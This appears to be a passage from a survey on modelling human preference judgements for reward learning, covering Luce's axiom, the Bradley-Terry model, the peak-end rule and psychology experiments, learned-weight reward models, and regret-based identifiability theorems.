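Q(a) is the value of taking action a, including what the agent expects to follow. The proof needs three actions, but two are enough to show how the quantities are related. If the actions are worth 1 and 0 and β is 1, the menu is worth ln(2.718 + 1), or 1.313. Losing the better action would reduce this by 1.313, and the agent chooses that action with probability 1 − exp(−1.313) = 0.731. Losing the worse action would reduce it by 0.313, and the agent chooses that one with probability 0.269. The menu is worth more than its best action because the agent values being able to choose.

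The theorem requires three actions, which limits its application to comparisons. With only two options, there is no third whose presence could change the odds, so any increasing function of the difference in value trivially satisfies the axiom. Pitis notes that this is the case when people compare pairs, and that the exponential is still natural there but does not follow from the axiom.

Comparing three segments two at a time does not restore the argument, because the axiom requires the odds to multiply only when all three options are on one menu. Three separate pairs are three menus. Under Thurstone's model, a person can choose A over B at odds of 3 to 1, B over C at 3 to 1, and A over C at about 10 to 1 without violating the axiom. The Bradley-Terry model requires odds of 9 to 1 for the last pair. Researchers can test this requirement but cannot deduce it from the axiom.

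Pitis also uses his axioms differently from Luce, who wanted to describe how people choose. Pitis's axioms prescribe how an agent should choose, so a person who violates them does not refute the theorem. The axioms do not concern partial returns, since Q(a) includes rewards that come after the action. Pitis leaves open whether his axioms for single actions imply that the odds between two whole trajectories are independent of the other trajectories available.

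He does regard the number of separate derivations of the formula as evidence of its importance. Kaufmann and colleagues mention another, from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random probabilities consistent with a given average reward. But most of these derivations either assume or imply independence of irrelevant alternatives, so their agreement is weaker evidence about how people choose than it would be if each started from separate facts about human judgement.

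### Segment length and the size of the error

In the partial-return model, each extra unit of summed reward multiplies the odds of choosing a segment by e^β. The person adds up the rewards perfectly and makes errors only when comparing the totals. For a fixed difference in reward per step, her choices therefore become more reliable as the segments get longer. Suppose each step of segment A earns 0.2 and each step of B earns 0.1, with β = 1. After 10 steps the sums differ by 1, and A wins with probability 0.731. After 40 steps they differ by 4, and the probability is 0.982.

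If a person misjudged each step independently, their accuracy would improve more slowly with segment length than the partial-return model predicts. Over n steps, the reward gap between two segments grows in proportion to n, while the typical accumulated error grows with √n because independent errors partly cancel. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows with √n, so making the segments four times as long only doubles it, whereas the partial-return model quadruples the log-odds. The sum of many independent errors also tends towards a normal distribution, which leads back to Thurstone's curve.

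A third possibility comes from *Weber's law* in the study of perception, which holds that people's ability to tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Someone who can just distinguish 100 grams from 110 can just distinguish 200 from 220. If summed reward worked like weight, lengthening both segments would not make them easier to tell apart, since sums of 8 and 4 have the same ratio as sums of 2 and 1. The table compares the three rules when all of them give 0.731 at 10 steps.

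| Steps | Sums of A and B | One error after a perfect sum | Independent error at every step | Weber's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 40 | 8 and 4 | 0.982 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| 160 | 32 and 16 | 0.9999999 | 0.993 | 0.731 |

The rules also make different predictions when segments are padded with steps that are equally good in both. Suppose the whole gap of 1 comes from a single step. The partial-return model gives a probability of 0.731 whether there are 10 steps or 40. With an independent error at every step, the extra 30 steps add noise but no signal, and the probability falls to 0.621 at 40 steps. Under Weber's law, padding makes the comparison harder if it adds reward to both sums.

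Weber's law cannot apply to rewards without some adjustment. It relies on proportions, which need a fixed zero and make little sense when one sum is negative, whereas the partial-return model gives the same predictions if any constant is added to every step of equally long segments. Still, the exponential formula assumes more than Luce's axiom, which also permits choices that follow Weber's law. A person whose strengths are a power of summed reward satisfies both the axiom and the law.

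If all segments have the same length, this need not matter much, because the fitted scale of the rewards adjusts to the typical amount of error at that length. Christiano and colleagues used one length per task. The problem arises when a system mixes lengths, or when it learns from short segments and then treats choices between whole trajectories as evidence on the same scale. The allowance for random answers described earlier keeps the probabilities below 0.95 but does not change how fast the log-odds grow before that limit takes effect.

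### Near-duplicates on a larger menu

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom comes from a 1960 review by the economist Gérard Debreu. In the modern version, given by Matějka and McKay, a traveller is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. The company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. Under Luce's axiom, all three options now have a probability of one third, so the train's share falls from one half to one third. It would be more natural for the train to keep its half and for the two buses to share the other.

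Pitis applies the objection to a language model that chooses among 11 equally good responses, 10 of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent and the one distinct response 9 per cent. He recommends grouping similar options, choosing a group and then choosing within it, which economists call nested logit.

The attention model avoids the problem because a decision maker who knows in advance that both buses are equally fast treats them as one option and gains nothing by investigating them separately. If she instead knows that exactly one bus is fast, and that the train's speed is halfway between fast and slow, she uses her attention to find the fast bus and never takes the train.

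Robots face near-duplicates all the time, because any path has countless neighbours that differ by a few millimetres. In *LESS is More*, Andreea Bobu, Dexter Scobee and their colleagues proposed dividing the strength of each trajectory by the density of similar ones:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(R) / density.

A trajectory's density is the sum of its similarity scores with all available trajectories. If three equally good paths pass to the right of an obstacle and one passes to the left, each path on the right has a density of about 3 and a weight of one third. The left path has a weight of 1, so its probability stays at one half, whereas the Boltzmann model gives it one quarter.

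The researchers tested this online with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check. One group saw one good path on each side of an obstacle and a bad path through it, and 47.5 per cent chose the left path. The other group saw the same paths plus two more good ones on the right. Based on the first group's answers, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, while the new model predicted 47.5 per cent. Of the 37 people in the second group, 41 per cent went left, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the new model's. The experiment used only one simple layout, and with a group of 37, the result is consistent with either a moderate or a complete similarity effect. People also favoured one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicted.

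In simulations, the model that had generated the demonstrations was the better one for inferring a reward function. The Boltzmann model learned too little from demonstrations in crowded regions, where many alternatives explained them equally well, and too much from those in sparse regions.

The researchers then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. Nobody knew the true reward functions, so the test measured only whether inferences stayed the same when the computer used different random samples of alternative trajectories. With one demonstration of the laptop task and samples of 10 to 100 alternatives, the new model was more consistent than the Boltzmann model. With 300 or more, the two did not differ significantly. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest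 sample size.

### Objections that remain with two segments

The bus problem does not arise when a person chooses between only two segments, because there is no third option to take a share from either. The correction in *LESS is More* also has no effect on pairs. A is as similar to B as B is to A, so both segments have the same density, which cancels and leaves the Bradley-Terry formula. The obstacle experiment is therefore evidence against the Boltzmann model of demonstrations, where a person chooses among all possible trajectories, but not against the same formula for pairs.

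Near-duplicates can still cause problems after the comparisons are over. Pitis cites 2023 work by Xu and colleagues showing that a reward model trained under the Bradley-Terry assumption can misrank responses when the candidates include many near-duplicates from one category.

Similarity also affects how hard a pair is to judge. The psychologist Amos Tversky discussed a traveller who is equally attracted to Paris and Rome. She will almost always choose a trip to Paris with an extra dollar over the same trip without it, but the dollar will hardly ever decide her choice between Paris and Rome. The Bradley-Terry model gives Paris and Rome the same score, so it has to predict that she is equally likely to choose Paris with the dollar over either one.

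In Thurstone's terms, the traveller's errors about the two Paris trips are nearly identical and cancel. Yellott shows that correlated errors make no difference if every pair of options is equally correlated. They matter when some pairs are more alike than others, which is common among segments. People may easily rank two clips of Hopper that differ only in how far the last hop goes, but choose almost at random between two clips with different gaits and the same gap in summed reward, in which case no single value of β fits both pairs.

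In 1969 Tversky reported that some people's choices between pairs of gambles formed cycles, apparently because they ignored small differences in one feature until those differences added up. Suppose a judge of driving clips cares most about smoothness but overlooks small differences in it. Clip A is slightly faster and slightly rougher than B, and B is slightly faster and slightly rougher than C. She chooses A over B and B over C for their speed. But she notices the larger difference in smoothness between A and C, so she chooses C over A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, whether or not the scores are sums of rewards, and whichever increasing function converts score differences into probabilities. Comparisons of language model answers provide evidence of how often real votes contain such cycles.

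A further objection is that people make some errors repeatedly. Boltzmann-rational people err at random, so their mistakes average out over many comparisons. But if a judge always mistakes fast leg movements for fast progress, more answers only make the learner more confident in the mistake. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) proposed a model of behaviour that allows for systematic error, and it predicted people's actions better than Boltzmann rationality did in their experiments. They argue that if a model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. Their experiments covered prediction and collaboration, and they left reward learning to future work.

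### Judges who differ and change

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues more broadly against treating people as rational apart from some noise, because feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert can judge situations that a novice cannot, and a conscientious person may evaluate an agent differently from a careless one. A doctor may check information from an AI system more carefully than someone using a phone assistant would. People also learn, tire and lose motivation while giving feedback.

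Some of these differences fit within the formula. A careful judge can have a higher β than a careless one, and β can fall as a judge gets tired. Differences in what people value do not fit, because β changes only how reliably someone follows a given reward function. Lindner and El-Assady report no new data in their position paper, so they show what the formula leaves out but not how much it matters. They also accept that researchers use simple models of people to make learning tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make it harder.

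*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the point about change by modeling someone who is still discovering what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. She chooses with Boltzmann probabilities based on her current estimates of the rewards, which gradually approach the true values. An observer can still learn her true rewards by finding the values at which the Boltzmann formula reproduces how often she has chosen each option. This result assumes that the rewards add up to a known total, which fixes their level.

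The researchers contrast a Boltzmann-rational person with a learner about whom the observer knows only that its average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero. The observer can learn which option is best by watching that learner, but cannot in general learn how much worse the others are. A Boltzmann-rational person keeps making mistakes at a rate that depends on how much reward they lose, so the observer can infer those differences from the mistakes. This makes the formula useful to a learning system, but the inferred sizes of the rewards depend on people making mistakes at the assumed rate.

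Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, grants that Boltzmann rationality misses nuances of human decisions, but defends it because it captures an important regularity. People make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and she thinks this probably explains why the formula works so well in practice. The defence is reasonable, but it applies equally to Thurstone's normal curve and any other curve that rises with the difference in value. The regularity also has exceptions. A trip to Paris plus a dollar is worth barely more than the trip alone, yet almost everyone would choose the trip with the dollar.

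## Whether people judge a sequence by its sum

The arguments from choice theory leave open whether people value a segment by adding up the rewards of its steps. Psychologists have tested a similar idea on experiences that unfold over time, mostly unpleasant ones, and found that people's overall judgements often differ from the sum of the moments. However, their participants judged pain, films and salaries, which is a different task from comparing clips of a robot.

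### What adding up assumes

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, weights them all equally, and falls with every further negative term. The table applies these properties to short segments in which every step is bad or neutral. The last column gives the segments' scores under the *peak-end rule*, a competing account from psychology that averages the worst moment of an unpleasant episode and its final moment.

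| Property of a sum | Segment A | Segment B | Sums | Probability of choosing A (partial-return model) | Peak-end scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order is irrelevant | −3, −2, −1 | −1, −2, −3 | −6 and −6 | 0.50 | −2 and −3 |
| Every step has equal weight | −2, −2, −2 | 0, −4, −2 | −6 and −6 | 0.50 | −2 and −3 |
| A longer bad stretch is worse | −3, −3 | −3, −3, −1 | −6 and −7 | 0.73 | −3 and −2 |

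In the top two pairs, the partial-return model rates the segments equally, while the peak-end rule favours A. In the bottom pair, segment B contains everything in A plus one mildly bad step. This step lowers B's sum but raises its peak-end score, so the partial-return model favours A and the peak-end rule favours B.

The model also assumes that the reward for a step depends on earlier steps only through the current state. Suppose that in one segment a kitchen robot fills a kettle, switches it on and waits, and in another it waits, switches on the empty kettle and then fills it. Switching the kettle on is useful in the first segment and harmful in the second, but a reward function can give the two actions different rewards only if the state includes the water level.

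Discounting would let steps count unequally, but only by making later steps count for less, whereas the peak-end rule gives the last step extra weight.

### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people always prefer less pain. They had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and the hand used in each. They then told the students to expect a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two students, or 69 per cent, chose the longer one.

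Suppose each second at 14 °C has a reward of −1 and each second of the warmer stretch a reward of −0.5. The rewards then sum to −60 for the short trial and −75 for the long one. With β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that the long trial will be chosen with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. A lower β moves the prediction towards 50 per cent but never past it, so random error can't explain why a majority chose the long trial. Under the peak-end rule, the short trial scores −1 and the long one −0.75, which fits the majority's choice.

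The 60 seconds that the trials share cancel out, so a learner that uses summed rewards could fit these choices only with a reward of about +0.026 for each of the extra 30 seconds. Under those rewards, holding a hand in cold water would be slightly better than not doing so.

The students also turned a dial to show their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average rating was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the last 30 seconds of the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 6 chose the short trial and 5 chose the long one. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because for those 11 the worst and last moments were about equally bad in both trials.

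On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, so forgetting the length doesn't explain the result. Their judgement of length correlated only weakly with their choice (0.16). Their memory of which trial had caused more discomfort overall was a much better predictor (0.80).

The sample was small, but the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial and got a similar result, with 24 of 37 participants choosing the long trial. They consider the choice a mistake because they doubt that anyone who had finished the first 60 seconds would have chosen another 30 seconds in the water over a dry towel.

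### How little duration counts

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, separated the length of an experience from how people felt during it. They used 12 plotless film clips, six pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times as long. Each of the 32 students saw half the clips in the short version and half in the long one, moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, and rated each clip as a whole when it ended.

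The most intense moment and the final moment, added together, predicted the overall ratings well, with average correlations of 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. The correlations for duration were 0.13 and 0.25, and controlling for the peak and the end reduced them to 0.06 and −0.02. Longer unpleasant clips got worse ratings, apparently because people felt worse as the clips went on and not because they took the extra time itself into account.

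Two pleasant clips got lower ratings when they were longer. Viewers rated the short version of a puppy clip 34 out of 100 and the long version 30, although their feelings stayed positive almost to the end. The rating for a clip of waves breaking on a beach fell from 51 to 45. If viewers had judged the clips by the sum of their momentary feelings, they would have rated the longer versions higher. However, only 16 people saw each version, so these two comparisons are less convincing than the overall pattern.

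Fredrickson and Kahneman summarise early results from a study by Redelmeier and Kahneman, which was published in full in 1996. 101 patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that took between 4 and 69 minutes. Their discomfort at the worst moment and in the last few minutes together predicted how they judged the procedure, both straight afterwards and a month later. Duration did not make a significant difference.

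*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal procedure or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument at rest for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the final minutes less painful, at 1.7 instead of 2.5 on a ten-point scale. Patients with the milder ending rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group. The difference is small, but the added time could only have raised the sum of the pain.

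Patients in the trial also rated "the total discomfort from the procedure". Longer procedures were no less intense on average, so they involved more pain in total, but the patients' ratings correlated only weakly with duration (0.10). The ratings correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or pain in the final three minutes (0.33) alone.

These results are stronger evidence against the sum than for the exact peak-end formula. In the trial, average pain predicted the answers better than either peak pain or final pain. For the unpleasant films, the final moment added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for the peak. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect that held across the conditions they examined. This effect was stronger than those of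 duration, the beginning, the least intense moment and the trend.

### Preferences for improvement

Order also matters when people choose between sequences of future outcomes. Economists usually assume that people want good outcomes early and that the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its parts. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) reports experiments that contradict both assumptions when people choose between explicit sequences. In a 1991 survey by Loewenstein and Sicherman, for example, 83 per cent of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The two salaries add up to the same amount, and the falling one is worth more with discounting.

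A sum that gave later steps more weight could reproduce a preference for sequences that improve. But Loewenstein and Prelec also find in *Negative Time Preference* that many people's preferences are not additive, so no fixed set of weights would describe them.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, reviews evidence that people prefer rising payments even when the total is lower, and prefer discomfort that fades over discomfort that grows. He suggests that people seek outcomes better than they expected. On the way to a goal, the size of these surprises roughly equals the rate at which prospects improve, so someone who seeks them will favour a rising sequence.

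A good ending may also be a sign of what comes next. A salary that rises over five years suggests higher pay in the sixth, and a robot that ends a segment close to its goal is well placed to reach it. Someone who prefers such a segment may be summing rewards correctly but including those they expect after it ends.

### Summing as a norm

Adding up the moments of an experience may be the right way to value it, even if people don't judge experiences that way. Fredrickson and Kahneman argue for this with the example of a patient who has a painful injection every day. If someone accepts that the difference in suffering between nine injections and seven is the pain of the eighth and ninth, they are already measuring overall suffering by adding.

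Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin made the case formally in 1997. They asked how to rank episodes from a record of how good or bad each moment felt, and assumed the following:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its value.
- Making a moment better never makes the episode worse.
- Replacing part of an episode with a better part makes the whole episode better, whatever the rest of it contains.

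They proved that anyone who accepts these assumptions must rank episodes by giving each moment a value and adding the values up over time. Choosing the long cold-water trial violates the assumptions. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the end of the short trial would leave its value unchanged under the first assumption, and making those seconds painful cannot improve it under the second. The assumptions also rule out a preference for one order over another, unless the order affects how the moments feel.

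This supports using summed reward as an agent's goal, but not as a description of how people judge the agent. If people make errors when they judge a whole episode, a learner that assumes they sum the rewards will treat those errors as evidence about the rewards, as in the cold-water calculation.

The argument also applies most directly to felt experience, where each moment matters in its own right. The value of a delivery robot's work, by contrast, depends mainly on whether the parcel arrives. A reward function can represent this by giving a large reward on arrival, but the argument about injections is no reason to think that people judge a delivery by adding up its moments.

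### From remembered pain to watched behaviour

The students in the cold-water experiment relied on memories of how they had felt in trials several minutes apart. The contractors who compared robot clips for Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had both clips in front of them and instructions about what to look for.

Duration neglect matters little when all segments have the same length, as theirs did within each task. Someone who judges by the average of all moments then fits the partial-return model as well as someone who judges by the sum, because the two differ only by a constant factor. Extra weight on the peak or the end is still a problem at equal lengths, as the top two pairs in the table show.

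In some psychological studies, the participants' position is closer to that of someone labelling clips. In a 1992 study by Varey and Kahneman, which Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants judged another person's experience from discomfort ratings taken every five minutes. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although its sum is 19 rather than 15. The average of the peak and final ratings explained 94 per cent of the variation in their judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3 per cent. The participants were not recalling their own pain, so faulty memory of it cannot fully explain these results.

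The doctors and nurses at the colonoscopies also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings. Their judgements, too, were related to the pain at the worst and final moments but not to the procedure's duration.

Knowing about the task in advance helped people account for duration only a little, if at all. In a second film experiment, Fredrickson and Kahneman asked 96 students to rank the clips by how they would affect most people. Half of the students learned about the ranking before watching, as someone hired to label clips would. For the unpleasant clips, the correlation between duration and unpleasantness was 0.24 in this group and 0.12 among those who ranked from memory. The difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers think duration neglect is a matter of attention and that people might overcome it if something drew their attention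 to time.

All these observers were still judging feelings. People who judge performance have better reasons to weight moments unequally. If a robot carries a glass smoothly across a room and drops it in the last frame, it makes sense to judge the segment mostly by that frame. The partial-return model can account for this with a large penalty for dropping things. It has more difficulty when the same event, in the same state, matters more in one segment than in another.

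### Rewards with a memory

One way to relax the assumptions is to let the reward for a step depend on what has already happened. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the return of a trajectory as

G = Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, h is a *hidden state* that summarises the past, and δ is the rule that updates h after each step. For the kitchen robot, h could record whether the kettle contains water. It could also represent something in the judge's mind, such as a mood or a memory of the worst moment so far. The learner has to infer the update rule along with the rewards.

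As with the network of Yuan and colleagues, the sum can then reflect a judgement of the whole segment, even one that follows the peak-end rule. For the segment −3, −3, −1 from the table, the peak-end score is −3 after one step, −3 after two and −2 after three. If each reward is the change in this score since the previous step, the rewards are −3, 0 and +1, which add up to −2, the peak-end score of the whole segment. Once rewards can depend on the past in this way, any judgement of a segment is consistent with the claim that people add up rewards.

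These rewards would also encourage an agent to end a bad episode with an extra, mildly bad step. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should exploit such biases or correct for them. They leave the question to others, but argue that the reward model has to represent the bias either way.

They tested the idea on five simulated tasks using neural networks that carry memory from step to step. In one task, a treasure was worth nothing until the agent had collected a key from another area, but the state recorded only the agent's position. A network without memory predicted the returns of new trajectories with a mean squared error of 7.76. The network with memory that performed best overall had an error of 0.39 on this task.

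The agents received the network's hidden state as well as its rewards, because otherwise they could not have known whether they had the key. With that network, the agents performed most like those trained with the true reward and hidden state. On two tasks they did better, perhaps because the learned hidden state was easier to use.

A program supplied all the labels in these experiments, which were exact returns for whole trajectories instead of comparisons. The results therefore show that a learner can recover rewards that depend on the past, but they are not evidence that people judge this way. To test the method with errors, the researchers swapped labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the best network with memory did as badly as the network without memory did on clean labels.

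### Learned weights for each moment

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, relaxed the assumption of equal weights as well. They give each segment the score

score = Σ_t w_t r_t

and put the two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward r_t depends on the segment up to step t, while the weight w_t depends on the whole segment, including later steps. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, this is the partial-return model.

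Suppose a segment has rewards of 2, 2 and −3, and the segment it is compared with has a score of 0. The rewards sum to 1, so the partial-return model gives the first segment a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. If the rewards are instead weighted by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is −2 and the chance falls to 12 per cent.

The network calculates its weights with an attention mechanism, which makes them add up to 1. The score is therefore a weighted average and does not automatically grow with the length of the segment. Fredrickson and Kahneman proposed the same kind of rule for people, with large weights on a few moments and none on the rest.

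Kim and colleagues tested the method on human preferences, labelling 100 to 1,000 comparisons for each task themselves. The agents then learned from fixed sets of recordings. The researchers compared their method with two others that add up rewards with equal weights, one with step-by-step rewards and one with a memory like the one Early and colleagues used. The table gives average results for four tasks in each group. In the maze and locomotion tasks, a score of 100 represents expert performance. The robot arm results are success rates in per cent.

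| Tasks | Step-by-step rewards | Rewards with memory | Preference Transformer | The task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The new method had the best average in every group, though simpler methods did better on some individual tasks. Memory alone helped much less than the full method, and it made the results worse on the robot arm. This suggests that the weights matter, but the two methods also used different kinds of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

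The researchers also looked at the weights in a successful and a failed segment from one of the mazes. The weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. A person would probably notice both moments, although two segments are only an illustration.

Better results on human labels do not show that the network has captured how people judge. The network also did well on labels from a program that always chose the segment with the higher sum of the task's own rewards, which is how a perfectly reliable judge would choose under the partial-return model. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the history helps the network produce rewards that are easier to train on. That would improve results with labels from any source.

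People and the program disagreed often on every task. In one maze example, the person considered which way the robot was heading and the program did not. But such disagreement can arise even if people add up their own rewards perfectly, because the task's reward may leave out something they care about. When human labels replaced the program's, performance fell more for the methods with equal weights than for the new one, which is better evidence that a plain sum misses something in people's answers.

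Kim and colleagues trained the agents on the rewards r_t without the weights. The weights help the network model people's choices, but the agent still maximises an ordinary discounted sum, so a moment that sways the judge doesn't automatically count for more in the agent's goal.

### When people interrupt a robot

People also reveal how they evaluate behaviour when they correct it. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and moved objects. They could stop the arm at any time and show it a better path, and the analysis covers 876 of these corrections.

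The study compared two accounts of how a person values a robot's behaviour in the moments before interrupting it. In one, the value declines steadily. In the other, which borrows from the peak-end rule, it rises to a peak and then drops. Each account implies an order of preference between neighbouring moments, and Wang trained a neural network to assign values that fit that order. The peak could come at a different time in each trajectory, so the program estimated its position while learning the values.

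The steady decline did better on both tests. One test used the learned values to infer where the person wanted the object to go. In the runs that Wang used to choose the settings, the mismatch between the inferred and true goals was 0.16 for the steady decline and 0.24 for the peak, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The other test had the program predict how soon the person would step in. With the best setting for the weight given to earlier moments in training, its average error was 0.94 seconds for the steady decline and 1.11 seconds for the peak. The steady decline also did better in the final comparison.

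The order of the moments clearly helped predict the next interruption. When Wang shuffled the learned values in time, predictions became significantly worse under both accounts.

The result does not contradict the peak-end rule, because that rule describes how people judge an episode once it is over. Wang's participants decided while the robot was still moving, and nobody asked them to rate the whole movement. The steady-decline account comes from a theory that people track errors as they build up and step in when the total is large enough, which is closer to adding than to remembering a peak. But Wang tested only whether the values fell from one moment to the next, which a person could notice without keeping a running total.

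## Theorems on which rewards comparisons can reveal

Even if people choose segments by summed reward, their choices may not contain enough information to train the right behaviour. Knox and colleagues proved that in some tasks, even an unlimited number of such choices does not determine which policies are optimal. They also proved that choices based on regret always determine this, provided that the person choosing can tell how well the agent could have acted.

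### Optimal advantage and regret

Write V*(s) for the state value of s, and Q*(s, a) for the return the agent can expect if it takes action a first and acts optimally after that. The *optimal advantage* of the action is the difference:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The *regret* of a segment is the total shortfall of its actions:

regret = −Σ_t A*(s_t, a_t).

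If every action has a certain outcome, Q*(s_t, a_t) is the reward r_t plus the value of the next state. The regret of one step is then V*(s_t) − r_t − V*(s_{t+1}), and two steps add up to

[V*(s_0) − r_0 − V*(s_1)] + [V*(s_1) − r_1 − V*(s_2)] = V*(s_0) − (r_0 + r_1 + V*(s_2)).

The value of the middle state cancels. The same happens to all the intermediate values in a segment of n steps, which leaves

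regret = V*(s_0) − (partial return + V*(s_n)).

In the three-by-three grid, each move has a reward of −1. The two segments both start in the centre, which has a value of −2, and both have a partial return of −2. One ends at the goal, which has a value of 0, so its regret is −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0. The other ends in the corner where the task began, which has a value of −4, so its regret is −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4. Each of its two moves adds 2 points of regret, one for the move itself and one for the extra move needed to make up for it.

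The regret model of Knox and colleagues uses each segment's negative regret in the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives the segment that reaches the goal a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 0.982, while the partial-return model gives it 0.5. The two models can also favour opposite segments. In another of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scraped car has lost any reward so far, so the partial-return model favours the car that is about to crash.

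When chance affects the outcome, Q* averages over what might happen, so regret doesn't depend on luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a bad bet even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

The regret and partial-return models agree on a pair of segments if outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The start values are then equal and the end values are both zero, so only the partial returns differ. The formula implies that the models also agree on any other pair in which the state value changes by the same amount in both segments.

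### What it means to identify a reward function

Knox and colleagues define identifiability by supposing that a preference model generates choices from a true reward function and discount factor, and that every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often. The learner knows the preference model and looks for the reward function and discount factor that minimise the cross-entropy loss. The preference model is *identifiable* if any pair the learner finds always has the same optimal policies as the true pair, for every task and every segment length.

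This definition does not require the learner to recover the exact rewards, so it can learn rewards that are all twice the true ones, for example. But a model counts as unidentifiable if the learner goes wrong in even one task, so an unidentifiable model may still work well in many tasks.

### Learning the size of a prize from mistakes

Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, so the agent should take it. If the gamble gives 9 instead of 11, its average reward is −0.5 and the agent should play safe.

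A judge who compares the outcomes by partial return and never makes a mistake prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether or not the gamble is worth taking. Her answers reveal the order of the three rewards but not their sizes, so a learner cannot tell from them whether to gamble. This proves that the partial-return model is not identifiable when choices are free of error.

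Mistakes can supply the missing information. The table shows how often a judge who follows the partial-return model with β = 0.1 would choose the worse outcome.

| Prize | Chooses playing safe over winning | Chooses losing over playing safe | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25.0% | 26.9% | Gamble |
| 9 | 28.9% | 26.9% | Play safe |

The learner should therefore recommend the gamble if the judge makes the mistake in the first column less often than the one in the second. With a prize of 11, it would take about 4,000 comparisons of each pair to separate the two rates by two standard errors. A more reliable judge makes both mistakes less often, so more comparisons would be needed. At β = 1, she would choose playing safe over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons, and losing over playing safe about once in 22,000.

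Oddly, the learner needs people to make mistakes, and the method works only if those mistakes follow the assumed pattern. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on a precise form of noise "an undesirable crutch". If the judge sometimes overlooks a win because it is hard to see on the screen, the learner will infer that the reward for winning is small. If she presses the wrong key in a fixed share of comparisons, regardless of the gap in reward, her mistakes can't be used to estimate the size of that gap.

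Knox and colleagues give a second proof showing that the problem also arises when outcomes are certain. In an illustrative case, an agent can leave a room by a one-step exit with a reward of −10, or by a two-step exit with a reward of −4 per step. The two-step exit is better because its total is −8. If the reward per step on that exit is −6 instead, its total is −12 and the one-step exit is better. A judge who compares single steps without error gives the same answers in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both better than −10. Longer segments don't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed segment length there is a task with an exit one step longer.

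### Adding a constant to every step

A second problem remains even when people make mistakes. Choices between equally long segments can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step. If a learner adds 2 to each step's reward, the sums of two three-step segments both rise by 6, so their difference and the probability of each choice stay the same. In the grid, this change turns the reward for each move from −1 into +1, and an agent trained on the new rewards earns more the longer it stays away from the goal.

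The constant is harmless if all trajectories from a given state last equally long, because it then adds the same amount to every return. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often prevent episodes from ending early.

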